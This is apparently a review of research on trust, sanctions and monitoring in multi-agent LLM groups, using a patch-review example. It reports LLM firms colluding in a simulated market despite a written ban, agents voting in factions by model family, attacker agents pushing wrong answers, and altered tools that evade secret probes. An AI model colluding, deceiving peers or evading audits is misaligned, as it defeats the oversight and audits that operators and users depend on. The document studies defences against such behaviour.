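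He also separates broken agents from hostile ones. Random mistakes, such as duplicate submissions and formatting errors, suggest a software fault, while errors that consistently favour bad content suggest an attack. A broken agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a slower queue, but the episode doesn't count as an offence. Quarantine has a time limit, after which the ordinary sanctions apply. However, a careful attacker could make its errors look random.

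Johnson tested the protocol on 100 simulated agents of seven behavioural types. Weighting votes by reputation raised the precision of the group's decisions by 3.2 percentage points under moderate attack and by 6.9 under heavy attack. The simulation never triggered the protocol's escalating sanctions, so it supports weighting but does not show whether the sanctions work.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that more punishment alone is not enough for groups of agents, because punishment can set off further punishment and a group may fail to repair cooperation afterwards. The paper therefore distinguishes sanctions from what makes them interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible.

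In the patch group, an interpretable sanction would let R's owner see which verdict broke which rule. A proportionate sanction would lower R's weight for a careless verdict and suspend R for a forged log. If the sanction were reversible, R could earn its rights back. Legitimacy is harder to define for software, but operators care whether a rival can get their agents banned, and they may withdraw good agents from a system they consider arbitrary. The position paper proposes testing these features by varying how groups enforce their rules and how offenders can return.

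### Fines in a simulated market

The best evidence that graduated penalties change agents' behaviour comes from an experiment on collusion between firms, not truthful reporting. In *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets via Public Governance Graphs* (January 2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had language models run two firms that sold the same two products. In each round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. The firms couldn't message each other, but they could still collude by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on a different product.

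One version of the market had no rules against collusion. In another, each firm's prompt banned it. In a third, a program without a language model checked the public figures for signs of market division and applied a fixed series of increasing penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort a suspension of, for example, five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired, and a firm could reduce its fines by competing again for two rounds.

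The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six pairings, with 90 runs of each version.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average level of collusion rose from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4. The enforced penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings.

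Exclusion played a small part in this. Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended a firm only 12 times. It rejected another 244 suspensions because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. The threat of suspension may still have helped. The firms also needed repeated correction, with at least one penalty or warning in 81 of the 90 runs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result by saying that collusion stops being profitable once the expected penalty is at least as large as the extra profit. The same reasoning applies to honest reporting. However, the firms under enforcement also received a notice every round with their status, the penalties and advice on how to recover, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this text from that of the fines. In the online marketplace described earlier, the text of a similar note probably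 caused much of the change.

The program also penalised the same signs of market division that the experiment used to measure collusion, so firms might have learned to avoid those signs while still keeping prices high. Lower profits are evidence against this, but fines account for some of the drop. The result is also difficult to apply to reports, because the market program could calculate everything it needed from public figures, while the patch group learns that a verdict is false only if an audit can reveal it.

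### The agent that disagrees

If a group without such evidence excludes whoever disagrees with the majority, it can remove the only agent that does its own work. When five agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a lone dissenter is right only 7% of the time. If instead four of them copy the patch author's summary, which is also right 70% of the time, their four votes provide only as much evidence as one, and the fifth agent is right in half of the cases where it disagrees with them. It will disagree on 42% of patches, while the copiers never disagree among themselves, so a rule that removes the agent most often in the minority would remove the fifth agent.

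Groups need dissenting agents to recover from shared mistakes. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of logical reasoning, found that successful debates depended on agents giving up a wrong consensus in response to a minority's reasoning. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) warns that social pressure during debate can also silence a correct minority, and that existing methods cannot detect when this happens.

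A reputation system can easily add to that pressure. In Johnson's protocol, a vote against the final decision lowers the voter's score, even if the decision is wrong. It partly makes up for this by rewarding dissenters who are later proved right, and by sending disputes to reviewers who took no part in the original decision. The patch group could avoid the problem by leaving a disputed verdict out of everyone's score until somebody has run the patch.

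Letting agents vote each other out carries a further risk. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), 9 to 25 agents voted in rounds to remove peers until only a small group was left. Each removal needed about two thirds of the votes. The agents came from up to five families of open-weight models and had no reason to favour their own family.

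When labels showed agents which family each peer belonged to, the agents split into voting blocs along family lines. The match between blocs and labels, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.55 and 0.76. It was almost as high (0.55 to 0.69) when the labels were false, and never exceeded 0.08 without labels. Labelled groups also failed more often than unlabelled ones, and with 12 agents their success rate was about 39% lower.

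This game had no bad agents and no right answer, so the labels may have been the easiest thing to coordinate on. The game doesn't show that agents would expel an accurate member if they could see its record. But Del Giudice and colleagues found similar factions when agents answered difficult science questions, which have right answers. They recommend hiding model names from the agents but not from the software that runs the group, so that it can still count copies of one model as a single source.

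### Cutting links instead of members

A group can also limit an agent's influence by changing who hears it. For example, R's verdicts could go only to a colleague that reruns the tests, while R stays in the group and keeps building a record. Mistakenly restricting who hears an agent does less damage than mistakenly excluding it, because some colleagues may still hear it.

Sparse communication can help even when every agent is honest. In Zollman's models, researchers choose between two methods, try the one that looks better and share their results. If everyone hears everything, a few unlucky early results can persuade the whole group to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. With fewer links, some researchers don't hear about those results right away and keep testing the better method. The group finds the better method more often, but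 it takes longer.

However, agents with few links also have fewer opinions to check their own against. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, treat a false claim like an infection and ask whether a network can have enough links for accuracy but too few for errors to spread. In the simplest case, every agent has k links. Let τ be the number of times, on average, that a mistaken agent exposes each neighbour to the claim before somebody corrects it, and let q be the chance that an exposed neighbour adopts the claim. One mistaken agent then misleads

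R = q·τ·k

others on average. (This R is a number and has nothing to do with agent R.) If it is below 1, the claim tends to die out, and if it is above 1, the claim can spread widely.

Niu and colleagues set the minimum number of links by assuming that each agent follows the majority view among itself and its neighbours. If every judgement is independent and right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. The table shows what this means for a network of 32 agents with τ = 0.12.

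| Chance of adopting the claim (q) | Links per agent at which errors die out | Workable number of links |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | any number | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | up to 12 | none |

An intermediate number of links is therefore best only under some conditions. The group can link every agent to every other if agents are hard to mislead, but if they are easy to mislead, no number of links meets both requirements. Correlated errors would make the problem worse, because 16 neighbours would provide fewer than 16 independent opinions.

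The formula also assumes that an agent that gains a link sends as much to each existing neighbour as before. If each agent instead divides a fixed number of messages among its neighbours, each link carries less as links are added, and the average number of agents misled doesn't depend on the number of links. A designer who limits messages may therefore not need to cut links to reduce how many agents are misled.

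Niu and colleagues also ran a small test with six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented yes-or-no questions. They gave one agent a false claim and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. The average was 0.67 with two links per agent, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. For 12 of the questions they let the claim spread further, and it eventually reached 20% of the other agents with two links per agent and 33% with either four or five.

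These numbers follow almost entirely from the test's design. The prompt gave each agent a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and labelled every false report as 80% reliable. The model followed these figures in all 420 decisions, choosing the more reliable source or, when the two were equal, answering that it was unsure. Two of the six private sources were below 80%, so a third of the exposed neighbours accepted the false claim in every network. Extra links increased the number who accepted it only by exposing more neighbours. The test shows that grok-4.3 can choose between sources by their stated reliability. It doesn't show how easily the model believes false claims without reliability labels, and it didn't measure the benefit of extra links.

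### How many bad agents can a group tolerate?

Filtering individual messages is even milder than cutting links. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses such a method. A component is Byzantine if it can fail in any way, including by sending different information to different recipients. In each round, every agent rates its own answer and its neighbours' answers. It drops up to a set number, F, of the lowest-rated answers that score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. In the next round, it considers new answers from all its neighbours, including those whose answers it dropped.

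F is the number of unreliable neighbours that an agent should be able to withstand. For any two separate groups of agents in the network, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group, so that the filter can't cut the network into isolated parts. Withstanding more bad agents therefore requires more links, which also make contagion easier. But a good filter also lowers q, the chance that an agent adopts a false claim. In the 32-agent example, lowering q from 2/3 to 1/3 makes 16 to 24 links workable.

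Lee and colleagues tested groups of seven agents, up to three of them (43%) attackers. In the most demanding test, four honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked on competition mathematics with three attackers. The honest agents were right on every problem before they exchanged any messages. After six rounds of filtering and revising, they were right 93% of the time, compared with 10% under an earlier method that relies on each sender's stated confidence. The earlier method did worse because the attackers always claimed complete certainty.

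The filter prevented a very bad result, but a majority vote without any discussion would have done better. It would have solved every problem, because four of the seven agents had the right answer from the start. Communication helped more when honest agents were weaker. On 500 mathematics problems, pairs of weak agents improved from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, while the stronger agents gained about three percentage points.

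The attackers were also fairly crude. They sent stored answers from a weak model, attached a false confidence score, and did not adapt their arguments to the receiver. The filter depends on the receiver's judgement, so an agent that is confidently wrong may discard correct answers and keep its wrong answer.

*TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) tested higher shares of attackers. Six agents discussed each question over four rounds, and two, three or four of them began arguing for wrong answers in the third or fourth round. Before every round after the first, TodyComm changes which agents are linked, based on how they have behaved. It also decides whose final answers count. It learns to do both from practice questions with known answers. AgentPrune, an earlier method, removes links during training but can't react to agents that turn hostile later. The table gives the accuracy on general-knowledge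 questions for groups running on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025.

| | 2 of 6 attack | 3 of 6 attack | 4 of 6 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | 64.9% | 46.6% | 41.4% |
| AgentPrune | 69.3% | 55.3% | 53.4% |
| TodyComm | 72.1% | 68.9% | 64.7% |
| TodyComm with correct labels, no learning | 62.1% | 54.5% | 49.7% |

TodyComm tolerated a hostile majority far better than the alternatives, partly because the alternatives also counted every attacker's final vote. But a single honest agent working alone was right 70.6% of the time. The group was only slightly more accurate with two attackers, and less accurate with three or four. Limiting each agent to one incoming and one outgoing link raised the group's accuracy with four attackers to 70.6%, matching the single agent.

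For the variant in the last row of the table, Fan and colleagues told the system which agents were reliable, yet it did worse than the version that had to learn which agents to trust. With four attackers, it was right only 49.7% of the time. They explain that two honest agents are both right on only about 49% of questions, and that the system picks an answer at random when the two disagree.

That explanation can't be complete. If the system picks at random between two agents' answers, it should be right as often as the agents are on average, which is 70.6%. Its 49.7% is close to the score it would get by resolving every disagreement wrongly. Even with four honest agents, the variant scored 62.1%, also below the accuracy of one agent alone. Something else in the variant must have reduced its accuracy, perhaps the way it connected the honest agents.

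Even after a group excludes its attackers, the remaining honest agents can be wrong. Two equally accurate agents that settle disagreements at random do no better than one, and excluding four attackers from a group of six leaves such a pair. To do better, the group has to add independent agents or give the remaining two a way to find out which of them is right, such as running the patch.

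## How can misplaced trust be detected?

When a patch that R approved breaks the program, S, the agent that relied on R, may share the blame. S may have skipped a rerun that R's record justified, or it may have been right to trust R's verdict and had bad luck. To tell which, the group has to compare how much S relies on R with how often R is right.

### The trust gap

For a receiver i, a sender j and a kind of question k, the trust gap is

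gap(i, j, k) = trust of i in j on k − trustworthiness of j on k.

The group can estimate a sender's trustworthiness by checking its reports. To measure the receiver's trust, the group has to work out how accurate the sender would need to be for the receiver's behaviour to make sense. The receiver over-trusts the sender if this level is higher than the sender's estimated trustworthiness, and under-trusts it if the level is lower.

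One way to detect misplaced trust is to vary the charge for checking R's verdict with a rerun. Acting on a wrong verdict loses S 5 units, so S should skip the rerun whenever the charge exceeds 5 times the chance that R is wrong. If S starts skipping once the charge passes 0.5 units, it acts as though R were wrong 10% of the time, which puts its trust in R at 0.9. R's trustworthiness is 0.7, so S overtrusts R by 0.2.

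An average over the whole group can hide such gaps. Suppose S reruns half of R's verdicts and half of those from agent T, which is right 95% of the time. If each rerun uses 1 unit, S should rerun all of R's verdicts and none of T's. S therefore does the right total number of reruns, but it loses 1.25 units per verdict from R and 0.63 per verdict from T, instead of 1 and 0.25. An average can also hide gaps within one agent's work. If S treats R as 70% accurate on everything, its average gap is zero, but it under-trusts R by 20 points on interface patches and over-trusts R by 20 points on parallel code.

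The signed gap comes from research on how people rely on machines. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, built it into a chatbot that 15 people used for legal, financial and hiring tasks. The system reported over-trust or under-trust whenever the gap exceeded 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task. It took the chatbot's starting trustworthiness, 0.925, from a general-knowledge test rather than from the tasks themselves, so it reported under-trust at the start of every session. It also lowered its estimate of the chatbot before the user had seen the faulty answer, so even an alert user could appear to over-trust for one step. Such narrow limits would be hard to apply to R, because after 20 checked reports its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.10, and many gaps of 0.06 would be noise.

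### A game in which checking uses up coins

In June 2026, Chen used a survival game to measure trust between agents. Four agents must give a four-part password to escape, and each knows only the arithmetic puzzle behind its own part. A public record shows which agents endorse an answer to each puzzle, but not what the answer is. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all surviving agents, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. An agent that escapes scores the number of coins it has left.

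Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script that determines when it is right. The others aren't told when D is wrong, so they must infer it from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game, counting only games in which D was right, and the share of checks aimed at D's puzzle.

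| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only | Share aimed at D, no memory / D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% / 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% / 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% / 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% / 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% / 22% |

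With a reliable partner, the first four models cut their checking by about 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut it less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how much it checked.

After their teammate D failed once early on, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D. Chen describes the two Claude models as rechecking the whole team. That fits Opus, but Sonnet checked as often after the failure as it did with a perfect partner, so the failure seems to have had little effect on it. This difference between the models also depends on the number of failures. When D failed in the first two games, both Claude models aimed more than half of their later checks at D. When D failed in games four and five, after three good games, Opus's checks rose to 2.51 per game and Sonnet's to 2.87, so established trust could still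 be lost.

Failures close together had a longer effect than the same number spread apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after failures in games one and two, but only 24% when the failures came in games one and five. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was almost the same under both schedules, so the timing affected whom the models checked. Chen suggests that, by keeping running notes, the agents turn two adjacent failures into a firm judgement that D is unreliable. Averaging may explain part of the difference for Opus, because three of the nine games counted under the spread schedule came before the second failure.

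Flash, which checked constantly, had the lowest score under every schedule. Across the schedules with failures, its agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. In 99% of cases Flash's agents died because nobody volunteered, not because they trusted a wrong answer. However, the game favours quick decisions because an agent dies after every round of hesitation. Models that learned to trust D more did not always score higher, either. With a reliable D, GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checking much less than Opus or Sonnet, but it scored 3.44 coins per game, compared with 3.39 for Opus and 3.08 for Sonnet. The best policy also depended on how often D failed. When D failed in the first two games, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 3.79 coins to 1.92, while Sonnet fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

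Each model played only ten runs under each failure schedule and five with the reliable partner, so differences between models are uncertain. A real partner might react to being checked, but D followed a script and could not. The puzzles were also simple arithmetic.

### When less checking is a mistake

The drop in checking shows that agents relied more on D. D was always right in that condition, so the added reliance was justified and doesn't show over-trust. The same drop in checking R would be a mistake. Distinguishing justified trust from over-trust requires knowing how much checking is worthwhile.

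*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests models on 324 invented scenarios with three decisions each. The prompt states how partners behave and the loss from every action and error, so a program can calculate the best choice at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 97% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in 62% and Qwen3.8 27B in 57%.

Some models bought tests far too often. In 32 scenarios no test was worth its price, but Sonnet 5 still bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later losses by only 0.046. Often the test result could not have improved any later decision. Other models skipped useful tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of the 42 tests worth buying.

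A model can also react to evidence in the right direction and still choose wrongly. Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of histories that differed in the partner's record or in how the partner worked. Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in every pair, but it got both choices right in only 86% of pairs. After a partner's success it still bought a contract with more protection than it needed, and after a failure it bought an even stronger one. A monitor that checked only whether the model became more cautious after failures would have missed this error.

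These scenarios spell out the probabilities, which a working group has to estimate. The table compares the main ways of collecting the evidence.

| Method | What it needs | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly checking against a memoryless copy | Stable model, partner with a controlled record | Whether the change in trust was warranted | Many repeated games per model |
| Random audits | Ground truth, attributable messages, stable accuracy during the sample | Rare lies, and errors that the audit can't expose | A full check of each selected report |
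| Planted reports | Known answers that agents can't recognise, attributable messages | Errors unlike the planted ones | Constant supply of new cases, and a safe place to run them |
| Influence against accuracy | Attributable messages, answers before and after reading, ground truth | Influence through sources nobody recorded | Extra runs without the message |
| Cumulative sum | Steady stream of checked reports, stable behaviour before the change | Agents that were unreliable from the start | Audits, plus time spent on false alarms |
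| Test for coinciding errors | Ground truth, several agents on the same questions, a fair estimate of what independent errors would look like | An agent that is wrong alone | Duplicate work |
| Random tests of ignored reports | Ground truth, a known chance of selection | Kinds of report too rare to sample | Work on reports that will mostly go unused |

### Random audits

In a random audit, the group picks the reports by lot and counts the errors. How many it needs depends on the size of the gap and on how often it is willing to be wrong. Let p₀ be the accuracy that R claims, 90%, and p₁ its real accuracy, 70%. The group accepts a 5% chance of accusing an agent that really is right 90% of the time, and wants an 80% chance of catching R. In the usual approximation, these two choices give the factors 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of audits is

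n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²
= [(0.494 + 0.386) / 0.2]² ≈ 19.3,

or 20 audited reports. If the group audits 5% of reports, R will have sent about 400 by then.

In practice, the group would accuse R if at least 5 of the 20 reports were wrong. An exact calculation gives a 4.3% chance of accusing an honest 90% agent and a 76% chance of catching R, and it takes 25 audits to reach the full 80%. Smaller gaps need far more. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 250 audits, or 5,000 reports at the same audit rate. Each kind of question also needs its own sample. (An agent that fails such a test may still be honest, so the rules for warnings and appeals matter here too.)

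The audit also has to be better at catching errors than the agents it checks. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten coding agents almost always checked their own solutions but caught only 61% of the wrong ones. If audits of R were that weak, its 30% error rate would look like 18%. If the group knows what share of errors an audit misses, it can adjust for them. With the test suite that exposes 80% of wrong verdicts, the required sample grows from 20 to 26.

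Finally, the group has to know which agent made the mistake. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites earlier work in which attempts to trace failures identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. *PCM* (2026) proposes that a service outside the agents' control sign the results of their tool calls.

Logs can reveal over-trust. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed runs, something in the run contradicted the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A group can search for ignored contradictions after each failure, but it should also search some successful runs, because agents are sometimes right to ignore a conflicting message.

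### Planted reports

The group can test for misplaced trust by planting reports whose correct answers it already knows. To test whether a reviewer, R, is trustworthy, the group gives R a patch with a known fault. To test how much S, an agent that receives R's verdicts, trusts R, the group sends S a false verdict under R's name and records whether S reruns the tests. This second test takes place in a copy of the system where nobody will install the patch. The group must also send S true verdicts, because otherwise an agent that rejects everything would appear vigilant.

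Researchers have used this method on AI agents more than most others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) inserted one false message in each run and followed it into the group's final output. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) altered figures that passed between agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 98% of the altered percentages but only 70% of the altered dollar amounts, so good results on one kind of error don't carry over to another.

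Planted faults can test auditors as well. In *EAIR* (2026), AI auditors read records of 100 runs, 44 of which had a planted risk. Grok 4.20 Reasoning gave a verdict of risk in 18 of the 44. Another model, with a short free-text prompt, reported risks in all 44, but this is a good result only if it does not also report risks in clean runs.

A deceiver may learn to recognise the planted cases. *ProbeID* (2026) studies this problem in the software tools that agents call, where an attacker can replace a genuine tool with an altered one. If the altered tool gives correct results on a share ρ of inputs, then m secret, randomly chosen probes catch it with probability

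1 − ρᵐ.

At ρ = 0.9, 22 probes give a 90% chance of detection. If the attacker knows the probes in advance, no number is enough, because the tool can answer them correctly. In a test on 16 tasks, altered tools corrupted 93 of 1,476 calls without probing, and 20 of 1,159 with up to 512 probes per tool. R's owner would likewise soon recognise a fixed set of test patches.

### Influence compared with accuracy

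If S states probabilities, we can measure its trust in R by how much R's verdict changes them. Suppose S gives a patch a 40% chance of working before it reads R's "works", and 75% afterwards. The odds rise from 2/3 to 3, a factor of 4.5. If a sender is equally accurate on good and bad patches, and errs independently of what S already knows, then a sender whose verdict justifies multiplying the odds by f is right with probability f/(1 + f). S is therefore treating R as 82% accurate, and the gap is +12 points.

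Studies of how people take advice use a similar measure, the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the adviser's, as a share of the gap between the two. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) used it to show that people who saw outcomes relied more on an AI adviser over time, but relied on it less just after its advice had made them do worse.

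An agent may change its answer on a second look even if nobody has persuaded it, so measuring persuasion requires a control. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open-weight models, comparing three copies of a model that debated with copies that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. When agents changed their answers in debate, 49% to 65% of the new answers were fixed before the agent had written any reasoning, compared with 13% to 35% for agents working alone. The reasons an agent writes down are therefore weak evidence of what changed its mind, and removing a message to see whether the answer changes is a better test.

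Batra and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the sender. Changing its track record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of adopting its answer by 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7 in the three models. Describing it as a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public multiplied them by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. The agents were right to give track record more weight than status, but the prompt did not quantify "strong" and "poor", so it is unclear whether they gave it enough. If those words meant 90% and 50% accuracy, the right factor for a question with two possible answers would be 9. Labelling a peer's text as the receiver's own earlier answer multiplied the odds by 2.1 to 3.7, although the text was identical.

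Stronger models also differ in how they respond to rank. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents make estimates for a financial audit and then challenged those estimates. Claude Sonnet and Haiku changed their estimates more when the challenge came from a partner in the firm than when it came from a peer, but the study found no clear difference for Opus. Rank justifies a larger shift only if partners are right more often, so the group should compare each sender's influence with its accuracy.

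Agents can often tell which sender is most reliable. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models used past interactions to pick the most reliable of four peers. On hard science questions, stronger models picked correctly more than 85% of the time and small models 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But an agent can rank a sender correctly and still rely on it too much.

### Detecting a change

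An average over R's whole record reacts slowly when R's owner replaces the model. The cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection, reacts faster. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* that operators should monitor deployed models with methods of this kind.

After each audited report, the group takes the probability of that result if R's accuracy has fallen to 70%, divides it by the probability if accuracy is still 90%, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running score. A wrong report adds ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, and a right one adds ln(0.7/0.9), or −0.25. Whenever the score drops below zero, the group resets it to zero so that a long run of right reports can't offset later errors. When the score reaches a set limit, the group raises an alarm.

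In round numbers, an error adds 4 points and a correct report subtracts 1. With the limit at 12, three errors in a row are enough to trigger the alarm. An agent that stays at 90% accuracy causes a false alarm about once in 350 audited reports, while one that falls to 70% triggers the alarm after about 19 on average. At a 5% audit rate, this is about one false alarm in 7,000 reports and a delay of about 375 reports. A higher limit would give fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that every detector faces this trade-off, and that Page's method comes close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are very rare.

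The method needs a stable period for comparison, which language models don't always provide. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), quality declined from the first turn of long conversations, and in a replay of recorded sessions the best detector caught only 6.7% of the changes. The researchers then removed this background decline, took detectors tuned on GPT-4o-mini, and tried them on two other models. A cumulative-sum detector caught 6 of 18 changes in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 conversations where nothing had changed. Detectors therefore need tuning for each model, which is a problem when the change to be detected is a switch to another model.

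An alarm shows that R has changed, but S may have already noticed and started rerunning R's verdicts. The only way to tell whether S's trust still matches R's reliability is to check S's behaviour. If outcomes are slow to arrive, complaint rates like those in the simulated marketplace could be used to update the same running score.

### Errors that coincide too often

S can trust each colleague the right amount and still over-trust the group. The five agents read the same summary, so if S treats them as independent, it will be 98.6% sure when it should be 70% sure, even though the gap for each agent is zero.

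To test whether two agents' errors share a cause, the group checks both agents' verdicts on the same 100 patches. If each agent is wrong 30% of the time and they err independently, both should be wrong on about 9 patches, give or take 3. Finding 22 would point to a shared cause, and the group could then use the formula for correlated reviewers to work out how few independent opinions it has.

Agents may also be wrong on the same patches for a harmless reason, though, such as some patches being harder than others. Suppose half of the patches are easy, with a 10% error rate, and half are hard, with a 50% error rate. Two agents that never share anything will then both be wrong on 13 patches in 100, rather than the 9 that their average error rate of 30% would suggest. The group should therefore compare patches of similar difficulty. When questions have several options, some wrong answers also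 attract almost everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by using all other models' answers to estimate how often a pair would agree on a wrong option by chance.

Flaws in a test can look like shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that patterns within one model's errors appeared only when the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Much of the pattern across 24 models came from one small model that preferred certain answer letters. A faulty answer key also makes correct agents appear to err together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this and flagged 5.5% of its questions, but removing them barely changed the shared error.

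Most studies still find excess agreement after taking these precautions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset and 42% on another, about twice the rate expected by chance or more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in typical groups of people.

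Agents can also come to share errors by talking to each other. In the experiment by Batra and colleagues, three agents debated questions on which they had first disagreed. After twelve rounds, they were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone. Comparing agents' errors before and after they exchange messages can therefore show how much of the overlap comes from the exchange.

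### Reports that nobody acts on

Over-trust eventually leaves evidence, because somebody installs a bad patch and it fails. But nobody runs a rejected patch, so under-trust often leaves no evidence, in which case even a large improvement in R's accuracy would go unnoticed.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the example of a bank that sees whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. The bank can't learn from its accepted customers how many rejected applicants would have repaid. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail here even when the records contain everything the decision maker knew. These corrections give more weight to accepted cases that resemble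 the rejected ones, but a lender that never accepts a certain kind of applicant has no such cases to reweight.

The patch group can avoid this by testing each ignored report with a known probability. If S ignores an agent because it believes the agent is guessing, eight random tests are usually enough to check that belief. An agent that guesses has a 3.5% chance of being right on at least seven of the eight, while an agent that is right 90% of the time has an 81% chance. At a 5% testing rate, eight tests require about 160 ignored reports on average. The group can run the tests in a closed environment so that a bad patch does no harm. It must not let S choose which reports to test, since S would pick reports it already finds plausible.

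When the group combines these tests with other outcomes, it has to weight each outcome by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, the group might learn the outcome of all 80 reports it acted on, 72 of them right, and test 5 of the 20 it ignored, finding 2 right. Each tested report represents four ignored ones, so an estimated 8 of the 20 were right, and estimated overall accuracy is (72 + 8)/100, or 80%. Pooling the 85 known outcomes without weighting them would give 87%.

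Agents may not collect this evidence on their own. In 15 of Chu and Huang's scenarios, it was worth accepting a slightly worse result at first to learn about a partner. In one, booking routes from two advisers at once had an expected cost of 1.84 for the first decision, against 1.86 for relying on one adviser. But booking both revealed only whether at least one route had worked, and it raised the expected cost over all three decisions from 8.68 to 9.28. Sol chose the informative option in all 15 scenarios, Sonnet 5 in one and Haiku 4.5 in none. In seven matching scenarios that offered the same information as an explicit audit, Sonnet 5 bought it every time. A rule that labels the random test as an audit may therefore lead an agent to collect evidence that it would not seek if left to divide up the work itself.

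## When do rules achieve more than better judgement?

Labelling a random test as an audit would have helped Claude Sonnet 5 but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked for that evidence anyway. A group that can make only one improvement therefore has to find out whether a new rule or a stronger model would help more.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the patch group spends a month requiring a second agent to rerun the tests before a "works" verdict counts. If fewer patches fail, the group has still learned little about whether rerunning the tests helps. The patches may have been easier that month, and each verdict now uses two model calls, so the extra call might have helped even if it had been used for something else.

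A fair comparison uses the same patches and the same number of model calls with and without the rule. It also includes a stronger model working without the rule, because the group could have used one instead. Finally, it includes a version of the rule that keeps the procedure but removes the useful information. In the patch group, the second agent would still run tests and attach a log, but for the wrong patch. If this version helps just as much, the improvement didn't come from the test results.

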